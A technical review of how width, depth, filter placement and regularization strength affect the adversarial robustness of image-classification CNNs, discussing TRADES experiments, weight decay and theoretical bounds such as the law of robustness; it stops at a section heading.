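robust accuracy = natural accuracy + perturbation stability − 100% + share of images both wrong and unstable

They trained 34-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES for 100 epochs, three times for each setting. From epoch 75 they halved the learning rate every epoch to limit robust overfitting. They tested the networks with 20-step PGD at a step size of 0.007. These are the averages at λ = 6, the value from the original TRADES paper. The last column, robust accuracy divided by natural accuracy, is the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

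| Network | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Correct images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% | 62.7% |
| WRN-34-5 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% | 64.5% |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% | 63.8% |

For WRN-34-10, the sum is 84.90 + 67.25 − 100 + 2.03 = 54.18. Raising the widening factor from 1 to 5 increases natural accuracy by more than eight points and lowers stability by about one point, so robust accuracy rises sharply. Raising it from 5 to 10 lowers stability by another point but increases natural accuracy by only half a point, and robust accuracy falls by 0.27 points.

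Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to attack. The figures at λ = 6 support this only weakly, because perturbation stability also counts wrong predictions that stay the same. About nine in ten misclassified images are stable, probably because the attack pushes predictions away from the correct class, and these are already wrong. A more accurate network has fewer of these wrong but stable images. Their share drops from 21.5% on WRN-34-1 to 13.1% on WRN-34-10, which more than accounts for the two-point drop in stability. Correctly classified images are slightly more likely to keep their correct prediction under attack on WRN-34-10 than on WRN-34-1.

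The evidence is stronger for PGD adversarial training at its usual λ of 1. Stability falls from 66.48% at a widening factor of 1 to 62.23% at 5 and 61.62% at 10. The share of correctly classified images that remain correct under attack also falls, from 62.1% to 59.3% and then 58.5%.

Wu and colleagues also tracked the two terms of the TRADES loss during training. The term that penalises unstable predictions stayed higher for WRN-34-10 than for WRN-34-1. They argue that the lower stability of wide networks is not overfitting, because it appears on the training images. This pattern may not last once a network fits its training data closely. Mądry and colleagues' wide network ended with a total loss under attack of 0.0218, so the attack could hardly have raised its loss on training images.

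The loss also generally changed more steeply around training images in wider networks, in line with a bound proved in the same paper for simplified networks.

### A ranking that depends on λ

Adversarial training on wide networks is slow, so researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused the value on a large one. The TRADES value of 6 came from an 18-layer network. Wu and colleagues instead tried six values of λ at each width:

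| λ | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.81 ± 0.09% | 54.45 ± 0.16% | 54.18 ± 0.39% |
| 9 | 48.01 ± 0.06% | 55.34 ± 0.17% | 55.29 ± 0.45% |
| 12 | 47.87 ± 0.06% | 55.61 ± 0.04% | 55.98 ± 0.13% |
| 15 | 47.15 ± 0.13% | 55.49 ± 0.15% | 55.96 ± 0.09% |
| 18 | 47.02 ± 0.13% | 55.43 ± 0.12% | 56.43 ± 0.17% |
| 21 | 46.26 ± 0.19% | 55.31 ± 0.20% | 56.07 ± 0.21% |

At λ = 6, WRN-34-5 leads WRN-34-10 by 0.27 points, which is within the spread between runs. A researcher who tested only this value would see no reason to use the wider network. The best λ is 12 for WRN-34-5 and 18 for WRN-34-10, and with those values the wider network leads by 0.82 points, 56.43% to 55.61%.

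Choosing the highest of six results slightly overstates each network's accuracy, possibly more for WRN-34-10 because its results vary more. But WRN-34-10's lead does not depend on one unusually high result, because it is ahead at all four values from 12 upwards, by 0.37 to 1.00 points.

The best λ rises with width because wide networks lose less natural accuracy for each point of stability they gain. Raising λ from 6 to 21 increases the stability of WRN-34-1 by 5.84 points but lowers its natural accuracy by 7.31, so its robust accuracy falls. WRN-34-5 gains 5.88 points of stability and loses 5.19 of natural accuracy. WRN-34-10 gains 4.86 and loses only 3.16. The share of images that are both wrong and unstable barely changes, so robust accuracy rises whenever the gain in stability exceeds the loss in natural accuracy.

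With TRADES, each network is most robust when its stability is close to 72%:

| Network | Best λ | Perturbation stability | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 9 | 71.92% | 73.78% | 48.01% |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 72.00% | 81.59% | 55.61% |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 72.04% | 82.21% | 56.43% |

At equal stability, a wider network classifies more images correctly both with and without an attack. Most of the gain comes from increasing the widening factor from 1 to 5. Going from 5 to 10 roughly quadruples the number of weights but raises both accuracies by less than a percentage point.

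Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with PGD adversarial training at λ between 1 and 2. They set the penalty to zero whenever the attack failed to raise the loss, which would otherwise make it negative. The best λ again rose with width:

| λ | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| 1.25 | 49.24% | 53.10% | 51.97% |
| 1.50 | 49.11% | 54.15% | 53.25% |
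| 1.75 | 48.32% | 54.36% | 53.65% |
| 2.00 | 47.44% | 54.10% | 55.78% |

WRN-34-10 has lower robust accuracy than WRN-34-5 at every reported value of λ except 2.00, where its figure looks doubtful. Between λ = 1.75 and λ = 2.00, its robust accuracy rises by 2.13 points, while its natural accuracy falls by 0.11 and its stability rises by 0.04. All three changes can be right only if the share of images that are both wrong and unstable rose from 2.5% to 4.7%. At the other four values of λ, this share stays between 2.5% and 3.2%. If the robust accuracy at λ = 2.00 is an error, these results do not show WRN-34-10 overtaking WRN-34-5. It might still do so at values of λ above 2, which Wu and colleagues did not report.

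### Other attacks, datasets and architectures

Wu and colleagues also tested TRADES networks against three other attacks and repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100. The table shows the lead of WRN-34-10 over WRN-34-5, first with both networks at λ = 6 and then with each at its best λ of 6, 12 and 18.

| Dataset | Attack | Lead at λ = 6 (points) | Lead with λ tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | −0.27 | 0.73 |
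| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.88 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | FAB | 0.55 | 1.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | −0.25 | 1.41 |
| CIFAR-100 | Carlini–Wagner | 0.73 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | FAB | 0.99 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | Square Attack | 0.34 | 1.57 |

Tuning λ improves the wider network's robustness relative to the narrower one under every attack, but it changes which network is more robust only under PGD. Under the other three attacks, the results at λ = 6 already rank the networks correctly but understate the benefit of width.

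The best λ depends less on width in a DenseNet, a CNN in which each layer adds a fixed number of channels to those it receives. When each layer adds 12 channels, PGD accuracy is highest at λ = 6 (44.79%). When each layer adds 64, it is highest at λ = 12 (55.85%), but only 0.34 points higher than at λ = 6.

The best λ also depends on the defence. Wu and colleagues tried larger values with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the network's weights as well as its input images during training. On WRN-34-10, robust accuracy was 59.01% at λ = 6, 59.34% at λ = 12 and 58.72% at λ = 18. The 0.33-point gain from 6 to 12 came with a 3.62-point drop in natural accuracy. With this method, stability is already 73.95% at λ = 6, compared with 67.25% for plain TRADES, so a larger λ has less room to improve it.

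After fast single-step adversarial training on ImageNet at λ = 1, the wider of two versions of a 50-layer network had higher natural accuracy and lower stability, as on CIFAR-10. The reported ImageNet results cover only this value of λ, so they do not show whether wider networks need a larger λ on that dataset.

### Width Adjusted Regularization

Testing six values of λ on WRN-34-10 takes six full training runs. To reduce this computation, Wu and colleagues propose Width Adjusted Regularization, which tunes λ on a very narrow network and then adjusts it automatically while training a wide one. They assume that the best λ changes with width but that the best balance between the two terms of the loss stays roughly the same.

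The procedure has two stages:

1. Tune λ by hand on a narrow network. With a widening factor of 0.5, the best value was 6. At the end of training, record the ratio ζ between the natural loss and the increase in loss under attack. Here ζ was 30.
2. Train the wide network, starting from λ = 0. For each batch, attack the images, calculate the natural loss and the increase under attack, and adjust λ before updating the weights:

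λ ← max( λ + 0.1 · (ζ − natural loss / increase under attack), 0 )

Suppose λ is 10, the natural loss is 0.50 and the increase under attack is 0.02. Their ratio is 25, below the target of 30, so the attack is raising the loss too much relative to the natural loss. The rule adds 0.1 × (30 − 25) = 0.5 to λ, making it 10.5. The larger λ gives more weight to keeping the network's predictions stable, which should raise the ratio. If the ratio rises above 30, the rule lowers λ.

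Wu and colleagues compared this rule with reusing λ = 6 and with a full search over six values:

| Network | Method | Final λ | Robust accuracy (PGD) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | Reuse | 6 | 47.81% | 30 |
| WRN-34-1 | Search | 9 | 48.01% | 72 |
| WRN-34-1 | Automatic | 9.12 | 48.06% | 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | Reuse | 6 | 54.45% | 38 |
| WRN-34-5 | Search | 12 | 55.61% | 120 |
| WRN-34-5 | Automatic | 14.37 | 55.62% | 38 |
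| WRN-34-10 | Reuse | 6 | 54.18% | 50 |
| WRN-34-10 | Search | 18 | 56.43% | 192 |
| WRN-34-10 | Automatic | 16.43 | 56.46% | 50 |

The automatic rule matches the search to within 0.05 points. For WRN-34-10, it takes 32 hours of training plus 18 hours of tuning on the narrow network, about a quarter of the search's 192 hours. The tuning only has to be done once, so training all three networks would take 82 hours instead of 384. The difference would be smaller with a less thorough search. Every λ from 12 to 21 comes within half a point of the best result on WRN-34-10, so a researcher could get most of the benefit from two or three runs.

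Under AutoAttack, a WRN-34-10 trained with the automatic rule scored 54.73%, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network. Wu and colleagues took the TRADES figure from a public leaderboard and trained their own network with a different learning-rate schedule, so some of the 1.65-point gain may not be due to λ.

### Width and weight decay

Weight decay also affects how much a network gains from extra filters. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 with PGD adversarial training at two common values of weight decay, with these results under PGD-10:

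| Weight decay | WRN-34-10 | WRN-34-20 | Gain from width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 52.08% | 51.39% | −0.69 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 56.60% | 57.57% | 0.97 |

Raising the weight decay adds 4.52 points to the robust accuracy of WRN-34-10 under PGD and 6.18 points to that of WRN-34-20. Doubling the width appears to lower robust accuracy at the smaller weight decay but raises it by about a point at the larger one. As with λ, the order of the two networks changes only under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the wider network has higher robust accuracy at both values.

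The apparent loss of 0.69 points could also be partly due to chance, because Wu and colleagues saw standard deviations of up to 0.8 points between training runs for WRN-34-10 alone. The evidence that a larger weight decay helps the wider network more is somewhat stronger, because the two gains differ by 1.66 points.

Differences in weight decay could explain why the studies of PGD adversarial training disagree. At λ = 1, Rice and colleagues found that the best checkpoint kept improving with width, while Wu and colleagues found WRN-34-10 slightly behind WRN-34-5. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Wu and colleagues adapted the public code for PGD adversarial training and TRADES, both of which use 2 × 10⁻⁴ according to Pang and colleagues' survey of settings. If Wu and colleagues kept that value, their networks were in the range where Pang and colleagues also saw no benefit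 from width under PGD. Their WRN-34-10 scored 50.12% at λ = 1, much closer to the 52.08% that Pang and colleagues reported at the smaller weight decay than to the 56.60% they reported at the larger one.

Wider networks may therefore need stronger regularization of some kind, with a larger λ being one way to provide it. With a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 reached 56.60% with λ unchanged. Wu and colleagues' networks reached about the same figure with λ tuned, although the test attacks differed slightly. An experiment that varied width, λ and weight decay together could show whether a wide network still needs a larger λ once its weight decay is high enough.

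### Width comparisons from 2026

Recent results also suggest that the effect of width depends on the training protocol. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, doubling the width from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 lowered robust accuracy by 2.99 points with SGD but changed it by less than 0.2 points with AdamW or Muon. The study's SGD learning rate was probably too high, so this drop is weak evidence against wide networks in general. It does show that a poorly chosen protocol can hide or reverse the gain Rice and colleagues found from the same doubling.

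*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) measured how much an attack increases a family of networks' capacity to fit random noise. Earlier theoretical bounds allowed this increase to grow with width, but in Chu's classification experiment it did not grow sharply as the networks got wider. This removes one theoretical reason to expect wide networks to overfit more under attack. However, Chu did not compare robust accuracies, and a network's capacity to fit noise does not determine its robust accuracy on real images.

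## What theory says about width and robustness

Some theorems suggest that extra width makes a network easier to attack, and others suggest that a network needs it to be robust. Most of them do not contradict each other, because they apply to different networks and different measures of robustness.

Nearly all of them use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. A local Lipschitz constant covers only inputs within the perturbation limit of one image, and equals the size of the steepest gradient there. Wu and colleagues use it to limit the damage an attack can do:

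increase in loss under attack ≤ ε · (local Lipschitz constant of the loss)

Under the usual ℓ∞ limit, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. If that sum is at most 2 everywhere within 8/255 of an image, no attack within that distance can raise the loss by more than 2 × 8/255 = 0.063.

### An upper bound that grows with width

Wu and colleagues tried to explain why perturbation stability falls with width by proving a theorem about fully connected ReLU networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. For a network with H layers of m units and an ℓ2 limit, they prove that with high probability

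size of the loss gradient anywhere within the limit = O(√(mH))

where O means "at most a constant times". Making the network ten times as wide raises this bound by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. They conclude that the local Lipschitz constant grows as the square root of the width, and that this is why wider networks are more vulnerable.

That conclusion does not follow, because an upper bound can grow while the quantity it limits stays the same or shrinks. For example, a gradient of size 1 at every width would satisfy this bound. To prove that gradients grow with width, Wu and colleagues would need a lower bound that grows with width.

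The theorem also barely accounts for training. It assumes that the first and last layers never change and that the weights in between stay very close to their random starting values. The proof splits the gradient into a part from the starting weights, which is of order √(mH), and a correction for training and the attack, which the assumptions keep small. The bound therefore essentially describes an untrained network. It does not contain λ, so it cannot explain why wide networks need a larger λ.

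Realistic attacks fall far outside the assumptions, which require ε to be less than c/(H⁶(log m)³) for some small constant c. Even with c = 1, ε would have to be below about 2.4 × 10⁻¹² for a network with 34 layers of 640 units. By comparison, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74.

The better evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who measured gradients while training Wide ResNets of several widths with TRADES on CIFAR-10. For each training attack, they recorded the largest gradient among its ten steps, measured by the sum of absolute values. Wider networks generally had larger gradients. This result covers real CNNs and the usual ℓ∞ limit, although ten steps can miss the steepest point. Some of the increase may not mean that predictions are easier to change, because the gradient is that of the loss, and larger scores can make the loss steeper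 without changing any prediction.

### Width, depth and initialization

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, measure robustness to random changes instead of the worst one. They change an image by a random amount within an ℓ2 limit, use the gradient to estimate how far the outputs move, and average over images and random changes. They call this average "perturbation stability", but "average sensitivity" describes it better because a larger value means a less robust network, the opposite of Wu and colleagues' usage.

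Their main theorem covers "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values, as in neural tangent kernel theory. For a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs and o outputs, the average sensitivity per unit of perturbation is at most of the order of

(√(H³m/d) · e^(−m/H³) + √(o/d)) · γ^(H−2)

Here γ measures the spread of the hidden layers' starting weights relative to He initialization, a common choice for which γ = 1.

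As width increases, the square root of H³m/d grows and the exponential shrinks, so their product rises to a peak at m = H³/2 and then falls towards zero. For a ten-layer network with He initialization on MNIST, ignoring constant factors, the bound is 4.6 with 16 units per layer, 15.4 with 500 and 1.3 with 4,096. At larger widths, it levels off at 0.11.

For a 34-layer network, the bound would peak at about 19,650 units. If filters count as units, the WRN-34 networks in the earlier width experiments are all well below the peak, with at most 640 per layer. In that range, the bound grows as √m, as Wu and colleagues' does. The estimate of the peak's location is rough because the formula leaves out constants and assumes a fully connected network.

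The bound grows with depth under He initialization but shrinks with depth under LeCun initialization, which starts the weights with half the variance. Halving the variance makes γ about 0.71 and divides the bound for a 34-layer network by 65,536. The smaller bound does not mean the network's predictions are harder to change, because each ReLU layer halves the strength of the signal and all the scores shrink together. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks initialized this way are also hard to train.

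A separate theorem covers networks whose weights start tiny and change a lot during training. For a two-layer network, it gives an upper bound on average sensitivity that falls steadily as width increases. But the theorem applies only to the early part of training, and it requires the width to be much larger than the square of the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, that means far more than 2.5 billion units.

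Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer. At every depth, average sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased. In two-layer networks that started with tiny weights, it fell over the whole range of widths.

They also tested CNNs with 4 to 10 layers, using He initialization. The main difference from the fully connected networks was that depth mattered much more. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the tested networks most similar to a Wide ResNet, average sensitivity again increased with depth but rose and fell only slightly as width increased. All these networks had ordinary training, so the experiments do not show how width affects average sensitivity after adversarial training.

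### The law of robustness

The best-known argument that robust networks must be large concerns networks that fit noisy data. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) conjectured in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* that, for most datasets, any two-layer network with k neurons that perfectly fits n data points has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(n/k). Keeping the constant small would then take roughly one neuron per data point, whereas fitting d-dimensional data takes only about one neuron per d points. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, a small constant would take about 50,000 neurons, and fitting alone about 16. They proved special cases of the conjecture, including one where n is about equal to d.

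In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a version for networks of any depth. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, gives it, up to logarithmic factors, as

Lip(f) ≳ ξ · √(nd/p)

where p is the number of parameters. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and they include noise that nobody could predict from the input. ξ is the amount by which the network's squared error on the training data is below the noise level. A positive ξ means that the network has memorised some of the noise.

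The proof is a counting argument. The output of a smooth function on random, high-dimensional input is almost always close to its average, so a given smooth function matches the noise with a probability of roughly exp(−ndξ²/Lip²). A family of networks with p parameters contains about exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about ndξ²/Lip², and rearranging this gives the law.

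On CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. The factor √(nd/p) is about 18 for WRN-34-1, which has half a million weights, and 1.8 for WRN-34-10, which has 46 million. WRN-34-10 can therefore be up to ten times smoother than WRN-34-1 before it reaches the limit.

The law is useful for showing how the lower limit on the Lipschitz constant scales, but the limit itself is tiny. If 1% of two-class labels were flipped at random, ξ could be at most 0.04. Peter's version has an explicit constant of 1/512, which lowers the limit for WRN-34-1 to about 0.0014. By comparison, a function that goes from −1 to 1 between two images one unit apart has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2.

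The law also needs assumptions about the data and a limit on the size of the weights. Three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law even with unlimited weights, which confirms the original conjecture for them up to a logarithmic factor. The proof assumes inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere or from a Gaussian distribution.

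One of Shmalo's corollaries covers a network with a single convolutional layer and counts each filter once for every position where it is applied, so 16 filters at 1,024 positions count as 16,384 neurons. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant for 50,000 images is then about 1.7, and it drops to 1 at 49 filters. Bubeck and Sellke's law, which requires bounded weights, counts each shared weight only once, so it gives a minimum of about 96 for the same 16 filters.

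Bubeck and Sellke assume that smooth functions of the input stay as close to their averages as they would for Gaussian data. Peter shows that a weaker kind of concentration is enough, but the full-strength result then holds only up to a limited number of parameters. With 50,000 images, that limit is below 800,000 parameters. WRN-34-10 has far more, and for networks of its size Peter proves only a weaker bound. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the concentration assumption and proves a bound of order n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and it would be only 1.005 with a hundred times as many images.

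Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work by Bombari and others on random-features models, in which only the last layer is trained. Under their measure of sensitivity, these models are not robust at any size, while some neural tangent kernel models become robust once p reaches about nd.

### Parameters needed for robust memorisation

In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) ask how large a ReLU network must be to classify N training points correctly even after each one moves by some ℓ2 distance. They express that distance as a fraction ρ of half the smallest gap between points with different labels. At ρ = 1, the regions around the closest such pair touch, and no continuous function can separate them.

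| ρ | Parameters that are enough (ignoring logarithms) |
|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) |
| above 1/(5√d) | N · d² · ρ⁴ |

In the smallest range, robust memorisation needs no more parameters than ordinary memorisation. For 50,000 images the size of CIFAR-10's, that range ends at ρ = 7 × 10⁻⁸. In the middle range, the network may make errors in an arbitrarily small part of the region around each point.

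Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require a first layer with at least ρ² · min(N − 1, d) units. Their example has one point at the origin and one point a unit along each of the d axes, with the origin labeled differently from the rest. If the first layer has m < d units, the input can move in some directions without changing that layer's output. At least one of the axis points lies within √(m/d) of those directions. If ρ is larger than √(m/d), an attack can make the first layer's output the same for that point and the origin, so no later layer can separate them.

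At ρ = 0.5, this requires 768 first-layer units for inputs of CIFAR-10's size. For ℓ∞ changes and ρ above 0.5, it requires 3,072, one per input value. A Wide ResNet easily meets both requirements, because its first layer applies 16 filters at 1,024 positions, giving 16,384 outputs. The bounds on total size are too far apart to be of much use for these networks. At ρ = 0.5 and ignoring constants, they are about 2.4 million and 30 billion parameters, and WRN-34-10 lies between them.

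The assumptions of the law of robustness imply that memorising noise takes a number of parameters roughly proportional to n. Kim and colleagues' count is only √N because their result allows each weight to hold more information. Fifty thousand arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain 50,000 bits, so a network with √50,000 ≈ 224 weights would need more than 200 binary digits per weight to memorise them. The law excludes such networks by limiting how large the weights are and how sharply the output can depend on them, and ordinary training would be unlikely to find such networks anyway.

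### From smoothness to test accuracy

The law of robustness concerns a network's smoothness, whereas robust accuracy depends on how it performs on new images. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared error. If a function has Lipschitz constant Lip and an attack can move each input by r, then its robust training error is at most

(√(training error) + Lip · r)²

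A smooth function that memorises noise has a robust test error of at least the noise level. With a noise level of 0.04, a training error of 0.01 and Lip · r = 0.05, its robust training error is at most 0.0225, which is at least 0.0175 below its robust test error. Such a function therefore looks more robust on its training data than on new data.

More and colleagues combine this gap with a measure of how well smooth functions can fit random noise. They obtain the same n^(1/d) bound as before for the whole class of smooth functions. The bound for functions with a small robust error also depends on the size of the attack. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so neither predicts how width affects the gap.

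### Which results conflict

| Result | Networks covered | What the theorem limits | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | weights close to their starting values | steepest gradient near an image | upper bound grows as √m |
| Zhu and colleagues, lazy training | weights close to their starting values | average response to random changes | upper bound rises, falls, then levels off |
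| Zhu and colleagues, tiny starting weights | two layers, early in training | average response to random changes | upper bound falls |
| Law of robustness | any trained network that has memorised noise, with bounded weights | steepest slope anywhere | lower bound falls |
| Kim and colleagues | the best possible weights, trained or not | size needed to resist every change near the training points | more units allow larger changes |

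Wu and colleagues' theorem gives an upper bound and the law of robustness gives a lower bound, so the two are compatible. In a deep network of width m, the number of weights grows as m², so the lower bound falls as 1/m, while the upper bound rises as √m. Widening the network therefore extends the possible range in both directions, and training determines where in that range the network ends up.

Wu and colleagues compare widths at the same λ, while the law is a comparison of networks that fit noisy labels equally closely. A wide network can therefore be steeper than a narrow one at λ = 6 and still could become smoother at a higher λ. The law may not apply at all to a network whose training was stopped early, because such a network may not have memorised any noise.

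All the main theorems use ℓ2 distances, while most of the CIFAR-10 experiments use an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ∞ attack can change one network's output up to √3,072 (about 55) times as much as another's, even when their ℓ2 gradients are the same size. A theorem about one limit may therefore give the wrong robustness ranking under the other.

The clearest conflict is between Wu and colleagues' claim that gradients grow as √m and Zhu and colleagues' finding that average sensitivity eventually levels off. For a network with one output and CIFAR-10-sized inputs, a random change has about one seventieth of the effect of the worst change of the same length at every width, so averaging over random directions does not explain the conflict. If Zhu and colleagues' theorem is correct, typical gradients stop growing in very wide networks with lazy training.

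The two groups' measurements may still be compatible, since Wu and colleagues' networks were probably too narrow to show the fall. Neither group reports gradients for adversarially trained CNNs wider than the point where Zhu and colleagues' formula predicts the peak.

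## Where the filters are placed, and width against depth

The width experiments so far mostly widened all three stages of a network by the same factor. Two networks with the same number of weights can differ greatly in robust accuracy and in the amount of computation they need, depending on where their filters are placed.

From one stage of a Wide ResNet to the next, the number of channels doubles while the grid shrinks from 32 × 32 positions to 16 × 16 and then 8 × 8. At equal widening factors, a block in the second stage has four times as many weights as one in the first, and a block in the third has sixteen times as many. But each stage applies its filters at a quarter as many positions as the one before, so every block needs the same amount of computation. For a network with Dᵢ blocks and widening factor Wᵢ in stage i, the totals are roughly proportional to

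weights: D₁W₁² + 4·D₂W₂² + 16·D₃W₃²

computation: D₁W₁² + D₂W₂² + D₃W₃²

The last stage of WRN-34-10, which holds three quarters of the weights, therefore does only a third of the computation.

### Narrowing or shortening one stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the stages of WRN-34-10 separately. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD adversarial training and tested them with 20-step PGD. In the width experiments, they set one stage's widening factor to 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 and left the other two at 10.

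Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy until the width factor reached 4, and narrowing further changed it little. Narrowing the last stage to a factor of 4 raised robust accuracy, but narrowing it further to 2 lowered it. The best network, 10-10-4, has 17.05 million weights, compared with 46 million for WRN-34-10, and needs about 28% less computation. The paper reports the 10-10-4 network's robust accuracy as about 54% in the text and 54.99% in a table, compared with about 52% for WRN-34-10.

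For depth, they trained all 125 networks with 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage. Among networks with about 20 million weights, robust accuracy varied by about six points depending on block placement, and some of these networks were more robust than others with more than 80 million. The standard 5-5-5 arrangement ranked 45th. The top-ranked network, 9-7-1, has 22.19 million weights and matched the robustness of 10-10-4. It has half as many weights as WRN-34-10 but needs 13% more computation by the formula above.

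The highest of 125 results probably overstates that network's robustness. The pattern across the five most robust networks is more convincing, because all of them had only one or three blocks in the last stage. If the depth of that stage made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1%. The last stage still helps, since removing it entirely lowered robustness by two points.

A bigger concern is the weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues found that doubling the width of WRN-34-10 improved robustness to PGD only with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. A smaller last stage may partly make up for weak weight decay, so the advantage of 10-10-4 might shrink at the higher value.

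### The same design at other sizes

Huang, Wang and colleagues then scaled the 10-10-4 design up and down:

| Widening factors | Weights | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5-5-2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15-15-6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20-20-8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

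The 5-5-2 network is more robust than WRN-34-10 and has less than a tenth as many weights. Above 10-10-4, quadrupling the number of weights improves robustness by less than half a point.

The largest network, WRN-34-R, was more robust than WRN-34-12, which has 66.46 million weights, when both were trained with the same settings. Its lead under AutoAttack was 0.85 points with PGD adversarial training, 1.63 with TRADES and 1.27 with MART, a variant that gives extra weight to misclassified images. With 500,000 extra images and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the lead was 0.60 points. The smaller lead is consistent with the design partly replacing weight decay, but the extra images could also explain it.

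WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 have about the same number of weights, but WRN-34-R needs about twice the computation. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) reports 19.1 billion operations per image for WRN-34-R, 9.6 billion for WRN-34-12 and 18.6 billion for a third network, WRN-46-14. With TRADES training, the AutoAttack accuracies, averaged over three runs, were 53.23% for WRN-34-R, 51.97% for WRN-34-12 and 52.63% for WRN-46-14. WRN-34-R therefore leads WRN-34-12 by 1.26 points, but it leads WRN-46-14, which needs roughly equal computation, by only 0.60 points, although WRN-34-R has only about half as many weights as WRN-46-14.

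Narrowing the last stage also helped other CNNs, by smaller amounts. AutoAttack accuracy rose by 0.81 points on VGG-11 and 0.20 on DenseNet-121, and both networks had fewer weights than before. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a narrower last stage, scaled back up to its original size, gained 0.66 points under PGD-10.

### Why the last stage might be different

Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the result through the Lipschitz constant. They prove that, for a CNN with independent Gaussian weights, its expected value is at most the product over all layers of

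(m · √(channels in) + (m − k + 1) · √(channels out)) · σ

where m is the side of the grid, k the side of the filter and σ the spread of the layer's weights. The bound grows with width and, in general, exponentially with depth. Like Wu and colleagues' theorem, it is only an upper bound.

The bound also gives no reason to treat the last stage differently. Reducing any stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 multiplies the term for each layer inside it by √0.4, or about 0.63. In the experiments, however, narrowing the first two stages reduced robustness, while narrowing the last increased it.

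For each test image, Huang, Wang and colleagues divided the change in the network's output under PGD-20 by the size of the change to the image, then averaged these ratios. Narrowing the last stage lowered the average and raised perturbation stability. Narrowing the first stage lowered the average within that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage also lowered it for the whole network, but natural accuracy, stability and robust accuracy did not improve, so a less sensitive output is not enough to make a network more robust. The researchers suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, but they do not test this separately.

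### Deeper or wider at the same cost

Gowal and colleagues varied depth and uniform width together, using PGD adversarial training and a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives robust accuracy under their strong set of attacks, with the result for 500,000 extra unlabelled images in brackets:

| Layers | Widening factor 10 | Widening factor 15 | Widening factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% (58.41%) | 51.79% (59.81%) | 51.78% (59.90%) |
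| 34 | 51.18% (58.52%) | 51.12% (59.61%) | 52.91% (60.90%) |
| 40 | 51.89% (59.47%) | 52.18% (60.44%) | 53.19% (60.97%) |
| 46 | 52.02% (59.40%) | 52.74% (60.56%) | 53.24% (61.14%) |

WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 each have roughly 146 million weights and took about five hours to train. The deeper network, WRN-46-15, was 0.96 points more robust on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.66 points more robust with the extra images. Repeated baseline runs had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the 0.96-point gap is about three times the difference expected from chance alone.

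Without extra images, doubling the width adds an average of 1.3 points across the grid, and going from 28 to 46 layers adds 1.2. But doubling the width roughly quadruples the weights and computation, while the extra layers increase them by only about 75%. With the extra images, width adds 1.8 points and depth 1.0, so depth has a smaller advantage relative to the weights and computation it adds. Even the deepest networks gained from more filters, so the results favour increasing both depth and width rather than replacing one with the other.

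### RobustResNet

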